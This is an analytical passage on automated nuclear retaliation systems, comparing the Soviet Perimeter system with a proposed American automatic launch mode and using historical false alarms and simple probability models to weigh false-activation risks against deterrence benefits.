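| Succession and dispersal | Dead leader | The most senior survivor, or a named deputy | Confusion about who is in charge |
| Predelegation | Dead leader and broken link | A senior commander | Mistaken or unauthorised use |
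| Letters of last resort | Dead leader and broken link | The prime minister in advance, or the captain if the letter says so; the captain judges whether to open it | The captain wrongly concludes that the state is gone |

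## Partly automated designs, from Perimeter to a switchable system

Retaliation has several steps, and a state can automate some of them and leave the rest to people. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, which required officers in a bunker to act on the sensor readings before missiles could launch. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design would automate more of the process, but the president would choose when to give up control. Both are called a dead hand, although they would behave very differently in a false alarm.

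### The choices in a design

The dead man's switch on American bombers, which acted when the aircraft fell too low, was a form of automated retaliation on a very small scale. In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin call it the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System and say that early B-52s carried it in case enemy defences disabled the crew. The name suggests that the bombs separated from the aircraft, but their short description doesn't mention this. Engineers call such a device fail-deadly because a breakdown sets it off instead of making it safe.

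Even this device required several design decisions. Its designers automated the sensing and the detonation, and used low altitude as a sign that the crew were dead or helpless. But an altimeter reads the same whether enemy fire or engine failure brought the aircraft down. If the crew were unconscious, nobody could veto the explosion, and the only delay was the time the aircraft took to fall. The device controlled only the bombs on board, and its target was whatever lay below, possibly an ally's territory.

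The designer of a national system faces the same decisions on a much larger scale:

- **Which steps are automatic.** A machine can sense an attack, authorise a response, transmit the order or launch the missiles. It can do any one of these without doing the others.
- **When the system is armed.** It might run all the time, only in a crisis, or only after a warning of attack.
- **Who can veto a launch.** A veto held by the president works differently from one held by an officer in a bunker, because a real attack may kill the president.
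- **How long it waits.** Missiles in silos may not survive a long delay. Submarines can wait for days.
- **Which forces and targets it commands.** It could control a few missiles or the whole arsenal, and aim at cities, military bases or something else.
- **Whether anyone can stop it.** People may be able to cancel an order before the missiles leave. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

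### How Perimeter was meant to work

In the working paper *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, writes that the Soviet command system could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links. The designers wanted the probability of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

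The Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably had to confer before sending the preliminary command. They would have sent it from portable terminals called Cheget, which Leonid Ryabikhin identifies as the "nuclear briefcase" in a Nautilus Institute account of Russian command. The command did not order a launch, so Podvig thinks the leaders could have sent it without being certain that an attack was under way.

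Podvig relies heavily on *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, the 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, the retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter. Together with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book Podvig edited in 2001, his paper gives roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis or after a warning, the leaders send the preliminary command. This also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
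2. Sensors look for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post checks whether it can still reach the supreme commander and the General Staff's central command post.
4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is out of contact, the duty crew at the reserve post can order retaliation with its own codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
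6. Missiles in silos that receive the signal can launch without their local crews. Relay stations probably pass the order on to submarines and bombers.

Yarynich told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the system would shut itself down if the line to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, on the assumption that living officials could decide. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the period, has described the duty crew as three officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground.

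Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on missiles, said in an interview printed in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) that each command rocket was linked to a particular group of launchers. The plan assumed that crews would already have aimed the missiles at economic targets and infrastructure instead of enemy missiles. That makes sense for a system that acts late, since many of the enemy's silos would be empty by then.

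Nobody has published the duty crew's orders. Podvig calls the crew's degree of autonomy unknown, though he believes someone would still have had to assess the situation as a whole. The orders matter more than the number of officers in the bunker. If the crew had to launch whenever the instruments showed explosions and a dead line, they were like the officer with the red light, and Perimeter would count as automated retaliation despite having a crew. If they could look for other evidence and refuse, Perimeter was a form of predelegation with an automatic check on when the authority took effect.

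### Whether the Soviet Union built an automatic version

John Hines, a former US Army specialist on the Soviet Union, interviewed retired Soviet officials in the early 1990s and heard conflicting accounts of Perimeter. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told him in December 1992 that a system was in place to launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button", but leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis.

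Kataev described a similar system, in which the command rockets could launch either on an order from the centre or through the Dead Hand mechanism. With Dead Hand, a leader removed a block and left the launch to automatic triggers at each rocket. He said it was "definitely operational by the early 1980s".

General Andrian Danilevich, a former assistant to the chief of the General Staff, was less consistent. He first told Hines that a rocket would signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons" after seismic readings showed a massive strike. Hines pointed out that in the American version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, someone had to press a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed but did not make clear whether this was also true of the Soviet rockets. Later in the conversation, he said that an automatic system could start an accidental war and that the Soviet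 Union had rejected the idea. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a leading missile research institute, also said that engineers had designed an automatic system but that the military had turned it down. He said the chief of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice, which is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's own account.

A 1985 memorandum supports the people who denied that a fully automatic system was working. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a short article by Podvig, reproduces part of the memorandum, which was written by Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's department for military industry. Kataev had advised the head of what appears to be the same department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that top commanders would activate in a crisis had not received adequate attention. He would hardly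 have been asking for such a system if one had been working since the early 1980s.

Podvig concludes that Soviet leaders did not give the idea enough support and that the command system never operated in this way. The 2001 chapter describes another automatic version that designers considered and rejected. The supreme commander would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and it would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners feared that they might be unable to stop it. A false warning followed by a broken communications link could have started a war even if nothing had exploded on Soviet soil.

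Some of the disagreement may come from confusing two kinds of automation. Bruce Blair wrote that command rockets could launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". In a discussion below his 2006 article, Podvig replied that individual missiles could launch without their local crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. Blair later called the system semi-automatic. Korobushin's account is harder to explain this way, because he described the triggers that would launch the command rockets themselves. He raised the subject while arguing that an American policy of targeting Soviet leaders "would have been futile", so he had some reason to make retaliation sound inevitable.

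On the best reading of this evidence, the Soviet Union deployed the rockets, the links and the sensors, and considered at least two ways of doing without the crew, but kept it. The memorandum is stronger evidence than recollections from seven or more years later. But much of the equipment for an automatic version existed, and removing the crew from the sequence might have been a fairly small change that outsiders would not have noticed.

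Western writers still describe the system in incompatible ways. A RAND analysis of how a nuclear war might start inadvertently describes Dead Hand as "an automated system" that can launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description also fits Perimeter with its crew, since the officers in the bunker are not national leaders, but readers could easily take it to mean that no person is involved.

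### What is known of its present state

By most accounts, Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a similar claim from Thompson's 2009 article. Blair thought that a newer bunker at Kosvinsky, in the Urals, had restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate after the older radio links near Moscow became vulnerable. But in 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, suggested that Perimeter might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

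It is unclear how automatic Perimeter is now. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russia's published nuclear doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles. A 2024 revision extended this to data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. He thinks these passages may be partly meant to make an attacker less certain. He expects that the basic procedures have stayed the same, because the geography and short warning times that shaped them have not changed.

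### Whether Perimeter let leaders wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter on the grounds that it let Soviet leaders wait out an uncertain warning. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the statement in Thompson's article that the Soviets had "built a system to deter themselves".

The argument holds up fairly well when put into numbers. Suppose a leader believes with probability x that a warning is real. Launching at once would certainly deliver retaliation, but if the warning is false it starts a nuclear war, with a loss of L. Waiting avoids that mistake. If the attack is real, though, retaliation follows only with probability p, and the leader counts a failure to retaliate as a loss of F. Launching at once looks better only when x(1 − p)F is greater than (1 − x)L, or

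**x > L/(L + (1 − p)F).**

Making later retaliation more likely raises p, which raises the confidence a leader needs before launching. The table keeps L at 100 and uses the earlier invented figures, in which enough weapons survive 90 percent of the time. A perfect machine always launches them. A duty crew is willing to launch them 80 percent of the time, so the overall chance of retaliation is 72 percent.

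| Chance of retaliation after waiting | Confidence needed if failing to retaliate is as bad as a mistaken war (F = 100) | Confidence needed if it is a tenth as bad (F = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, with vulnerable command | 61% | 94% |
| 72%, with a bunker crew | 78% | 97% |
| 90%, with a perfect machine | 91% | 99% |

A cautious leader would hold back in nearly every doubtful case even without the system. It makes much more difference to a leader obsessed with answering any attack. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson also quoted, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". The crew provides more than half of the benefit to such a leader, so the argument supports Perimeter but not full automation.

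It is less clear that Perimeter was the reason Soviet leaders could wait. Podvig has changed his view of how ready they were to launch on warning. The 2001 chapter calls this the main option in Soviet doctrine, but the 2025 paper says the system relied on confirmed explosions. His reasons for the later view have little to do with command rockets. In the 1970s, American missiles were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars gave too little warning for a considered decision. The Soviet Union also planned to strike a fairly small set of targets, so it could lose most of its missiles and still carry out the plan. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

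Korobushin, however, told Hines that Soviet forces had prepared to launch while enemy missiles were still in flight. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first explosion, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. He argued that the country would not have spent billions of rubles on such a fast command system for any other purpose. The spending does show that the leaders wanted the option of launching before impact, but they could still have preferred to wait. There is no public record of a Soviet leader switching Perimeter on during a crisis, so nobody can say whether it ever stopped a hasty launch.

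This argument does not support a machine that itself launches on warning. Lowther and McGiffin compare their system to Perimeter, but their system's automatic mode responds when it detects inbound weapons. A president who switched it on would not be waiting for better evidence, because the machine would respond to the same uncertain warning that the president had hoped to wait out.

### What each safeguard gives back

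Any veto, delay or arming condition can prevent some mistaken launches, but it can also leave an attacker some hope of escaping retaliation. How much this weakens deterrence varies a great deal from one safeguard to another.

Perimeter's check for contact with the General Staff weakens deterrence very little. In a false alarm, Moscow is intact and the line probably works, so the leaders can stop the system. After a successful decapitation, the line is cut and the check no longer prevents retaliation. The leaders therefore have a veto mostly when they need one, and an enemy hoping to escape retaliation by killing them gains almost nothing from the check.

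The same check meant that Perimeter did not commit living leaders to retaliate, since they could survive an attack and still decide that there was no point. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union loudly promised a full response to even a single American nuclear weapon, but that in reality "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Perimeter guarded against dead leaders and broken communication links, but it did not solve the problem in the two-move game, so an enemy who understood this would have had a reason to leave Moscow's leaders alive.

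A crew's veto weakens deterrence more, because the officers could refuse to launch after a real attack. In the example above, it lowers the chance of retaliation from 90 to 72 percent. In the earlier invented figures, six of the 1,000 crises had an attacker whose threshold lay between 70 and 99 percent. If those thresholds are spread evenly, about four of the six fall between 72 and 90 percent, and in those crises the possibility that the crew would refuse would lead to an attack. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as an attack, the crew is worth having if it prevents more than about four mistaken launches in 1,000 crises. If the machine alone would launch by mistake in one crisis in 100, the crew would have to catch only about two in five of those mistakes. It might still miss them, because it would be looking at the same instruments.

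The harder the system is to destroy, the less risky it is to delay. Suppose the enemy has a 1 percent chance of destroying the bunker or the rockets in each minute after an attack begins. The system would have about an 86 percent chance of still working after 15 minutes, and about 55 percent after an hour. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos could, which would have given the crew more time.

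Switching the system on only in a crisis greatly reduces the time in which it can fail. A machine armed for 10 days a year is off for 97 percent of the year. But it may be off when a surprise attack comes, which is when leaders have the least chance to switch it on. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* considers an attack without any preceding crisis very unlikely, even at the worst moments of the Cold War, so the lower risk of failure probably outweighs this drawback. That risk falls by less than 97 percent, however, because the machine would be on during the days when forces are on alert and a false warning is easiest to believe.

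These drawbacks suggest that a designer should start with checks that a real decapitation would remove anyway, then protect the system well enough to allow a delay, and give up a human veto last, if at all.

### The two-mode American design

The American design makes nearly the opposite choices. The table compares it with Perimeter and with the version that the Soviet planners rejected.

| Choice | Perimeter, as Podvig describes it | Rejected Soviet version | American automatic mode |
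|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Explosions and loss of contact | No stop order within a set time | Detection of inbound weapons |
| Who authorises the launch | The duty crew | The machine | The machine, using the president's earlier choices |
| When it is armed | In a crisis or after a warning | After a warning | In a nuclear crisis |
| Who can veto | Leaders who are still in contact, then the crew | Leaders, if the stop order gets through | The article names nobody |
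| How long it waits | Until contact is lost; in one account up to an hour | A set period | No period given; the aim is speed |
| Response | Surviving missiles, mostly at fixed targets | The same | The option chosen for the closest scenario |

Lowther and McGiffin describe Perimeter as closer to their own design than it was. In their account, the command rockets launch when contact with the leadership is lost, on the assumption that the leaders are dead. They leave out the check for explosions and the officers in the bunker, Perimeter's two main protections against a mistake.

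The proposal's own safeguard is a rule that several algorithms must agree. If they disagree, "human interaction is required". This is sensible in manual mode, but in automatic mode it sends the hardest cases back to people who may have only a few minutes or may already be dead. An enemy that could make the sensors disagree could also stop the system from retaliating automatically.

### When an attack fits no scenario

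The automatic mode matches the detected strike to the president's "closest" stored response. Some scenario will always be the closest, even if it barely resembles the real attack, so the system needs a rule for measuring how similar two attacks are.

Suppose the president has approved a limited strike in answer to 10 warheads aimed at a naval base, and an all-out strike in answer to 1,000 warheads aimed at the missile silos and Washington. The sensors then detect 300 warheads. That is closer to 10 if the system compares differences, which are 290 and 700, but closer to 1,000 if it compares ratios, because 300 is 30 times the smaller attack and about a third of the larger. The choice between a limited strike and all-out war would depend on which comparison a programmer had used. Including the targets and the country of origin would help, but someone would still have to decide how much each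 should count.

Adding more scenarios would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the Soviet General Staff's main manual on strategy, often told Hines that planners could prepare for 1,000 scenarios and the real one would be number 1,001.

The designers could program the system to act only when an attack closely matched one the president had considered, but it would then need instructions for every other attack. If it did nothing, an enemy could try to design an attack that the president was unlikely to have considered. If it handed the decision back to the president, the problem of a missing or dead president would return. If it launched an all-out response by default, the enemy could not avoid retaliation this way, but the system would use its largest response against the attacks it was least able to interpret. Lowther and McGiffin do not choose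 between these options.

The president might also have no clear answer to give beforehand. Hines asked Kataev what the Soviet leadership would have done if the United States had fired two or three nuclear missiles at remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause, Kataev said, "I just don't know." He had attended many high-level meetings on missiles and nuclear policy, but seemed never to have considered the question. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that leaders should therefore work through such cases in peacetime. But doing so is useful mainly because it prepares a leader to judge the real case, and the automatic mode would remove that judgement.

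### Switching to automatic in a crisis

Belyakov's memorandum proposed activating the Soviet system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Lowther and McGiffin propose almost the same thing for the United States, apparently without knowing that Soviet leaders had considered and dropped the idea.

They want the announcement to encourage restraint. It might, if the adversary had been thinking of killing the president and believed the announcement. But the adversary would also ask why the president had made it. A president who feared decapitation would want the automatic mode on, and so would one who planned to attack first and expected a counterattack on Washington. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* warns that even an ordinary nuclear alert may look like a willingness to use nuclear weapons and so escalate a crisis.

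For example, suppose an adversary thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States is about to strike first. It also expects a president to switch to automatic 80 percent of the time before a first strike and 40 percent of the time otherwise. The announcement should then raise its estimate of a first strike from 10 to about 18 percent. This increases the expected loss from waiting (W) and therefore the chance of retaliation needed to deter. If the adversary already thought American retaliation very likely, the announcement would increase its fear of a first strike but add hardly any deterrence.

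It would also be hard to reconcile with the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human judgement, which Shanahan cites as a sign of growing international agreement. During a crisis, Chinese leaders might not accept that the president had made the judgement in advance, and might begin to doubt other American assurances.

Turning the system off could be almost as awkward as turning it on, because returning to manual mode while the dispute continues might look like a concession. A president could therefore be tempted to leave it on for weeks. If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, the risk would reach about 0.6 percent after 60 days. In the earlier hypothetical example, that is the most risk the system's entire deterrent benefit could justify.

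## Trigger conditions and the risk of false activation

False activation means that the system acts when no nuclear attack has taken place. The last example used an invented figure, a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a mistaken launch. Nobody knows the chance for a real system, but it would depend largely on the trigger condition. Missile warnings, signs of nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership can each have a cause other than a nuclear attack.

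### What else could produce each signal

| Signal | When it arrives | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat of a rocket, detected by satellite | Soon after launch | Space launches, missile tests, fires, sunlight on clouds (as in a Soviet false alarm of 1983) |
| Radar echoes | Minutes before impact | The moon, satellites, falling debris, electrical interference |
| Flash of light | At the explosion | Lightning, meteors, wiring faults |
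| Seismic shock | Seconds to minutes after the explosion | Earthquakes, mine blasts, large conventional explosions |
| Pressure wave | Seconds to minutes after the explosion | Conventional explosions, meteors |
| Radiation | At once nearby; later as fallout | Reactor accidents, a damaged warhead |
| Loss of contact with leaders | At any time | Power cuts, broken cables, software faults, conventional attack |

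Missile warning is the only signal that comes early enough to launch missiles before they are destroyed in their silos, but many harmless events can trigger a false warning. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Officers held a conference to assess the threat. That autumn William Odom, an army officer on President Carter's national security staff, argued against launching Minuteman missiles on electronic warning. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the sensors were "just not good enough" to show whether American missiles were under attack, and that the Minuteman missiles would mostly hit empty Soviet silos.

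Explosions are better evidence, and in 1960 the United States began work on a system to report nuclear detonations automatically. A NORAD history says that its first phase was to cover the Washington area. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off a characteristic double flash, and few natural events produce that flash together with a blast wave and radiation. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released as much energy as a large nuclear warhead and caused a flash, a blast wave and ground tremors, but no nuclear radiation. The combination that General Korobushin described for Perimeter included radioactivity, so a working version should have ignored the meteor.

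A loss of communications is the weakest evidence of an attack because almost any fault can cause it. In the early 1960s, for example, fishing trawlers cut the undersea cables that carried American missile warnings.

### All the signals or any one of them

If any one signal is enough to trigger the machine, it will respond to almost every attack, but a false alarm from any sensor can also set it off. Requiring all the signals prevents a single false alarm from triggering retaliation, but then one failed sensor can stop the machine from responding to a real attack. If each of four signals independently appears in 90 percent of attacks, a machine that requires all four would respond to only about 66 percent of attacks. An enemy could also prevent retaliation by disabling one sensor.

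The rarity of nuclear attacks makes false alarms a bigger problem than a sensor's accuracy suggests. As an illustration with invented figures, let the chance of an attack on any day be 1 in a million. A sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real only 99 times in 1,099, or about 9 percent of the time. In general, if p is the chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the chance of a false alarm,

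**probability that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).**

The system could add a second sensor with the same error rates and require both to give an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. Over 100 million days, they would jointly detect about 98 attacks and produce 0.01 false alarms, so more than 99.9 percent of joint alarms would be real.

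But suppose that once in a million days the same fault makes both sensors give a false alarm. Such shared faults would cause only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms. Over 100 million days they would produce about 100 joint false alarms alongside the 98 real ones, so a joint alarm would be real only about half the time.

| Rule | Attacks detected | Chance an alarm is real, with independent errors | Chance an alarm is real, with the shared fault |
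|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| Either of two | 99.99% | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 98% | 99.99% | 49.5% |
| Any two of three | 99.97% | 99.97% | 50% |
| All three | 97% | Over 99.99% | 49% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a sensible compromise, since it catches more attacks than a single sensor does and still filters out isolated errors. But no voting rule removes the shared fault. Requiring all three to agree makes the last column slightly worse, because the machine misses a few more real attacks while the shared fault remains.

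The example overstates how often independent sensors would falsely agree, because it counts two alarms on the same day as agreement. A designer would require the alarms to come within minutes of each other, which would make chance coincidences much rarer. A shared fault would still set off both sensors together.

The assumed false-alarm rate, which works out at one in 274 years, is also optimistic. Between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning systems produced at least four false alarms serious enough for officers to convene a conference or begin preparing for retaliation. People rejected all four, so an automated system would need far better sensors or a way of rejecting false alarms as reliably as those people did.

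### The moonrise alarm of 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence, days after it began operating. The radar had picked up the rising moon, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history of the radar network. Thule's radars used two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. They detected something entering the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, whereas a missile would have crossed the gap in a minute or two.

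The computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, says that Strategic Air Command did the same.

Later retellings are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, gives the same figure in its report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention the figure in their accounts. Wright acknowledges that sources disagree about whether the staff stayed calm or panicked.

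An automated system set to launch at the highest alarm level would have launched in this case, but one that also required predicted impacts would not have. It is hard to know beforehand which checks to include. In 1957 the Air Force required the warning system's designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but the moon still caused one.

Passing vehicles and test equipment later caused false reports in one beam, and then orbiting satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both. A rule requiring both beams to agree would have rejected the reports from the vehicles and test equipment, but not those from the moon and satellites, because both beams used the same kind of radar and any large enough object in the right part of the sky could reflect both.

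### The silence of November 1961

On the night of 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radars. According to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, its officers had to decide whether an enemy had attacked or several supposedly independent communication routes had failed together. They alerted bomber bases across the United States, where B-52 crews started their engines but had orders not to take off. A B-52 already flying near Thule then radioed the radar station there and learned that there had been no attack.

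All the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated and cut off every line. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* instead attributes the outage to an AT&T switch in Colorado, which would also be a single failure. Phillips lists the radar at Fylingdales in England among the sites cut off, but this must be a mistake, because Ray says the radar first operated in September 1963.

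Because the officers believed the routes were independent, the silence seemed far more alarming than it was. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they had four routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the routes were independent, all four would fail together only once in a trillion days. If the daily chance of an attack were 1 in a million, and an attack would certainly cut all four routes, silence would almost certainly mean an attack. But if all four depended on the same relay station, and it failed once in 10,000 days, the chance that silence meant an attack would be only about 1 percent. A machine programmed to treat the routes as independent would have calculated that an attack was almost certain when none was happening.

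A 1 percent chance of attack justifies starting bomber engines, which has minor consequences and is easy to undo, but does not come close to justifying a missile launch. Wainstein and colleagues note that commanders could send bombers into the air on an ambiguous warning and recall them later, but could not recall missiles.

### Testing the claim about different algorithms

In their 2024 article in War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin defend their rule that several different algorithms must agree. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, an image the psychologist James Reason used for layers of protection against human error. Every slice has holes, but in different places, so an error that gets through one slice should be stopped by another.

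Requiring agreement helps with errors that the algorithms do not share. In the earlier example, it reduces false alarms from one in 100,000 days to one in a million. But if the remaining false alarms all come from a shared cause, adding more algorithms will not reduce them.

Algorithms that analyse the same sensor data are especially likely to share errors. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a rocket in satellite data, several programs may all identify it as one. The existing practice of confirming satellite warnings by radar is a better safeguard, because something that causes a false alarm in one system is unlikely to cause one in the other. A gas fire that resembles a rocket's heat in satellite data would not appear on radar as a track approaching the United States, and the moon, which can cause a false radar warning, would not register as a rocket's heat.

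Even different kinds of sensor cannot prevent an error that enters the system after their reports have been combined. On 9 November 1979, command posts received warning of a large Soviet attack that no sensor had detected. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system, and the national security adviser was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Officers identified the error by checking the sensors directly, but accounts differ over which sensors they used. CSIS names the early-warning radars, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says that six minutes after the warning, satellite data failed to confirm the attack. In June 1980, a single faulty computer chip put false missile counts on screens at several command posts. If several algorithms had received the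 same false data, they could all have indicated an attack.

Experiments on software also give reason to doubt that different designs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

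Neither experiment tested software that recognises missile launches, so their results don't show how often such programs would make the same mistake. But they suggest that some problems are hard for every program, whoever writes it. The system's designers should have to show that their algorithms fail independently.

Lowther and McGiffin also point out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 and none caused a nuclear explosion, which they credit to redundant safety features. This is encouraging, but 36 accidents are a small sample. Even if each had carried an 8 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of getting through all 36 without one would still have been about 5 percent. The accidents also tested physical safety devices, not the ability to interpret ambiguous evidence, which an automated launch system would need.

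### What testing cannot show

Peacetime launches can show how reliably a system detects missiles. In 1966 and 1967, a network of radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China detected 198 of 210 Soviet long-range missile tests, or 94 percent. But none of these launches was an attack, so data like these cannot train an algorithm to recognise the start of a nuclear war.

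Showing that spurious activation is rare enough would be even harder. To be 95 percent confident that it happens less than once in a million days, an operator would have to run the system without an error for about three million days, or more than 8,000 years. Simulations could cover millions of days much faster, but they would include only the unusual events their designers thought of. Wright observes that nobody considered the moon when designing the Thule radar, and that the problem was discovered only once the radar was in use. Software updates would add to the difficulty, since each could introduce a fault that was absent during earlier operation.

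A system built from peacetime data would also face unfamiliar conditions in a war, such as damaged satellites, jammed radars and perhaps nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. According to RTVI, Orlando argues that the slightest departure from standard procedure may paralyse or fool an AI system. Part of his evidence is that ChatGPT-4 could not explain its own reasoning, which is weak evidence about current models and weaker still about narrow software for interpreting sensor data. The general concern holds without that example, because engineers can test a detector against conditions they have recorded, but they have no recordings from the start of a nuclear war.

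### When conventional damage looks like decapitation

An enemy fighting a conventional war would have good reason to attack the satellites, cables and command posts that conventional forces use. Nuclear forces depend on some of the same equipment, a problem O'Brien calls entanglement, and the military's growing reliance on commercial communications adds to the danger. An attack meant to disrupt air and naval operations could blind missile-warning sensors or cut off the president's communications, even if no nuclear weapon were used.

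Suppose a decapitation strike would cut contact with the leadership 90 percent of the time, and ordinary faults cut it on 1 in 10,000 days in peacetime. A loss of contact in peacetime would then be 9,000 times as likely after a strike as without one. In a conventional war, bombing and cyberattacks might cut contact on 30 percent of days, so a loss of contact would be only three times as likely after a strike. It would therefore be weak evidence of a strike during the period when a president might have switched the system on.

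Wainstein and colleagues wrote that if an enemy deceived, blacked out or attacked the early-warning radars, the United States could treat this as a possible sign of attack. That made sense against a surprise nuclear strike, since an enemy could hardly disable the radars without revealing its plan. During a conventional war, the same reasoning could lead the United States to treat a limited attack on a radar as grounds for nuclear retaliation.

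A conventional attack could still trigger a system that requires evidence of explosions as well as lost communications. Conventional bombs dropped on a command post cause light, pressure and seismic shock, and they cut its communications. Radiation or the double flash of a nuclear explosion would distinguish a nuclear attack in most cases, though a conventional bomb that hit a reactor could also release radiation.

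An accident could produce the whole combination of signals. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire, flew over Thule Air Base after its crew had bailed out, and crashed on the sea ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in its weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. NORAD monitored the radar station near the base through a direct radio link, a relay through the B-52 itself, and a bomb alarm that turned red at the flash of a nuclear explosion. Phillips points out that if a weapon had exploded with its full nuclear force, the alarm would have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead. That would have looked like a successful attack, and comparing the three signals could not have shown that it was an accident.

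Bomb alarms could also fail together with other equipment. During the November 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, the alarms should have turned yellow to show that they had lost contact, but circuit errors caused two in different cities to turn red, the signal for a nuclear explosion. The civilian emergency planning office went on full alert, although the armed forces apparently did not. One power failure had produced both false reports of nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, which Perimeter's sensors and links were supposed to check separately.

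Designers could make the machine more tolerant of broken links and missing data. O'Brien replies that a system tolerant enough to ignore such damage might also fail to respond to the decapitation it was built for. A long delay reduces this trade-off, because people can often repair a link or find another one, as they did in 1961. During a long conventional war, though, there might be no working link left.

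### The break-even condition

Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how many attacks the system prevents. Let A be the yearly probability of a nuclear attack without it, and B the amount by which the system reduces that probability. Let m be the probability of a mistaken launch in a year if the system is armed all the time, and t the fraction of the year for which it is armed. Assume for now that the risk of a mistake is the same every day, and that a mistaken launch would cause about as much harm, H, as an attack. The expected yearly loss is AH without the system and (A − B)H + tmH with it. The system reduces the loss only if

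**B > t × m.**

This extends the earlier rule from a single crisis to a year. If a mistaken launch would do twice as much harm as an attack, the right-hand side doubles. The term m includes only the mistakes that the system adds. A president with a few minutes to decide might also launch on a false warning, so a defender could argue that a good machine would add few mistakes or even remove some. But no president has ever launched on a false warning, and there is no comparable record for a machine.

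With the invented figures used above, a single-sensor machine that was armed all year would do more harm than good even if it prevented every attack. It would launch by mistake on 1 day in 100,000, while the chance of an attack on any given day is only 1 in a million. A machine with two independent sensors would break even if it prevented about one attack in 10,000. With the shared fault, it would have to prevent essentially every attack.

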